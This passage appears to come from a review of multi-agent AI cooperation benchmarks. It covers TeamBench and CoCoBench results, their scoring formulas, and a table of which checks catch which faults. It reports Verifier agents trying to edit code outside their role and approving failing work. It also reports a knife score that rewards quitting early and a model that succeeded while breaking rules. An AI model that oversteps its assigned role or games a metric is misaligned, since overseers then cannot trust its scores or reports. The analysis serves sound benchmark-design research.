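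The Verifier approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests, and removing it raised the average score by 5.5 points. When the researchers only told the agents their roles, Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times, compared with 72 times when the system blocked these edits. The pass rates in the two conditions were statistically indistinguishable, so a team score from a benchmark that doesn't enforce roles may come partly from one agent doing another's job.

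CoCoBench, from August 2026, sorts 897 household tasks by the kind of coordination they involve. In some, agents must divide up the work, such as putting away groceries. In others, they must time their actions, for example when a cabinet has to stay open until everything is inside. Agents may also have to share a single knife, or pass objects to each other by placing them on a table. The results table gives success rates for four of the 11 models, with one model planning for the whole team.

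| Model | All tasks | Who | When | Sharing | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.8% | 57.3% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 38.1% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 89.4% | 47.1% | 75.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 95.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The smallest of these models is the best at dividing up work but never completes a handover, which an average over all tasks would hide. However, most of CoCoBench does not require a partner. Only the handover tasks limit each agent's list of actions to its own half of the route. One agent could do the other tasks, and the single knife would cause less trouble with no one to share it with. Average success across the models fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four, but CoCoBench has no solo run, so these figures do not show whether even the second agent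 helped.

CoCoBench also scores the coordination itself, and its knife score has a loophole. With $a$ attempts to take the knife, $c$ collisions, $L$ steps taken and $M^*$ steps in a reference plan, the score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{a}\right)\min\left(1, \frac{M^*}{L}\right).$$

A team that takes the knife once and then gives up early scores 1. This may be why the model Cosmos3-Nano-16B scored 0.86 on these tasks while succeeding in 1.7% of them.

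Checking separately whether plans broke the rules is more useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 63.1% of episodes but followed the rules in only 47.2%, so in at least 15.9% of episodes it succeeded while breaking a rule, for example by acting before a required earlier step was done.

### Information barriers and physical barriers

The heavy bar needs two arms because of $T$, the rules of motion. TeamBench instead limits what each agent can observe ($\Omega_i$) and do ($A_i$). A single controller with every agent's permissions would remove TeamBench's barrier, but a single controller of two arms would still have to use both.

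How long an agent needs its partner also varies. Once the Planner has passed on the requirements in full, the Executor can do the rest alone, but lifting a bar takes both arms the whole time. An information barrier therefore tests whether one agent tells another what it needs to know, while a physical barrier tests whether they act at the right moment. Even passing on information often went wrong in TeamBench. On average, only 21% of the essential details the Planner had identified appeared in the Executor's work, though this count misses details the Executor used without repeating them.

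CoCoBench roughly measures how much an information barrier lowers success. On the 240-task subset, one planner that saw everything succeeded 48.0% of the time. Separate planners, each with its own view, succeeded 36.7% of the time, or 39.6% if they could broadcast messages, which recovered about a quarter of the loss. The barrier was weak, because each separate planner still received the live progress report for the whole team.

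The most direct way to measure the effect of a cooperation requirement is to add it to an existing task. *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026) pairs ordinary household tasks with versions that require cooperation, and compares five planning methods on both. In the C-WAH simulator, the requirement lowered success by 0 to 10 points. In the TDW-MAT simulator, it lowered success by 12.5 to 45.8 points, though this result comes from only 24 pairs of tasks, each run once. The method CoELA lost no points in C-WAH and 37.5 in TDW-MAT, so the effect depends heavily on the task. Even in C-WAH, a timing measure for CoELA rose by 47 seconds.

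### What each check can catch

Each check catches some faults and is blind to others.

| Check | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agents | Success from a memorised script | Agents that watch the object but ignore their partner |
| Process counts | Idle partners and duplicated work behind a good score | Teams that avoid conflicts by doing very little |
| Solo baseline | Tasks that one agent can do, or does better | How well agents cooperate on a task where a lone agent must score 0 |
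| Withheld information, with a restricted run | Barriers that an agent can get round by guessing | Poor timing, since the agents need not act together |

A solo run with the heavy bar would show only that one arm cannot lift it. A blind test would show more about whether the arms respond to each other.

Soccer under the possession rule would pass both checks, since a lone player scores 0 and blind players would probably lose track of the ball. Only process counts would show that a player had touched the ball just to satisfy the rule.
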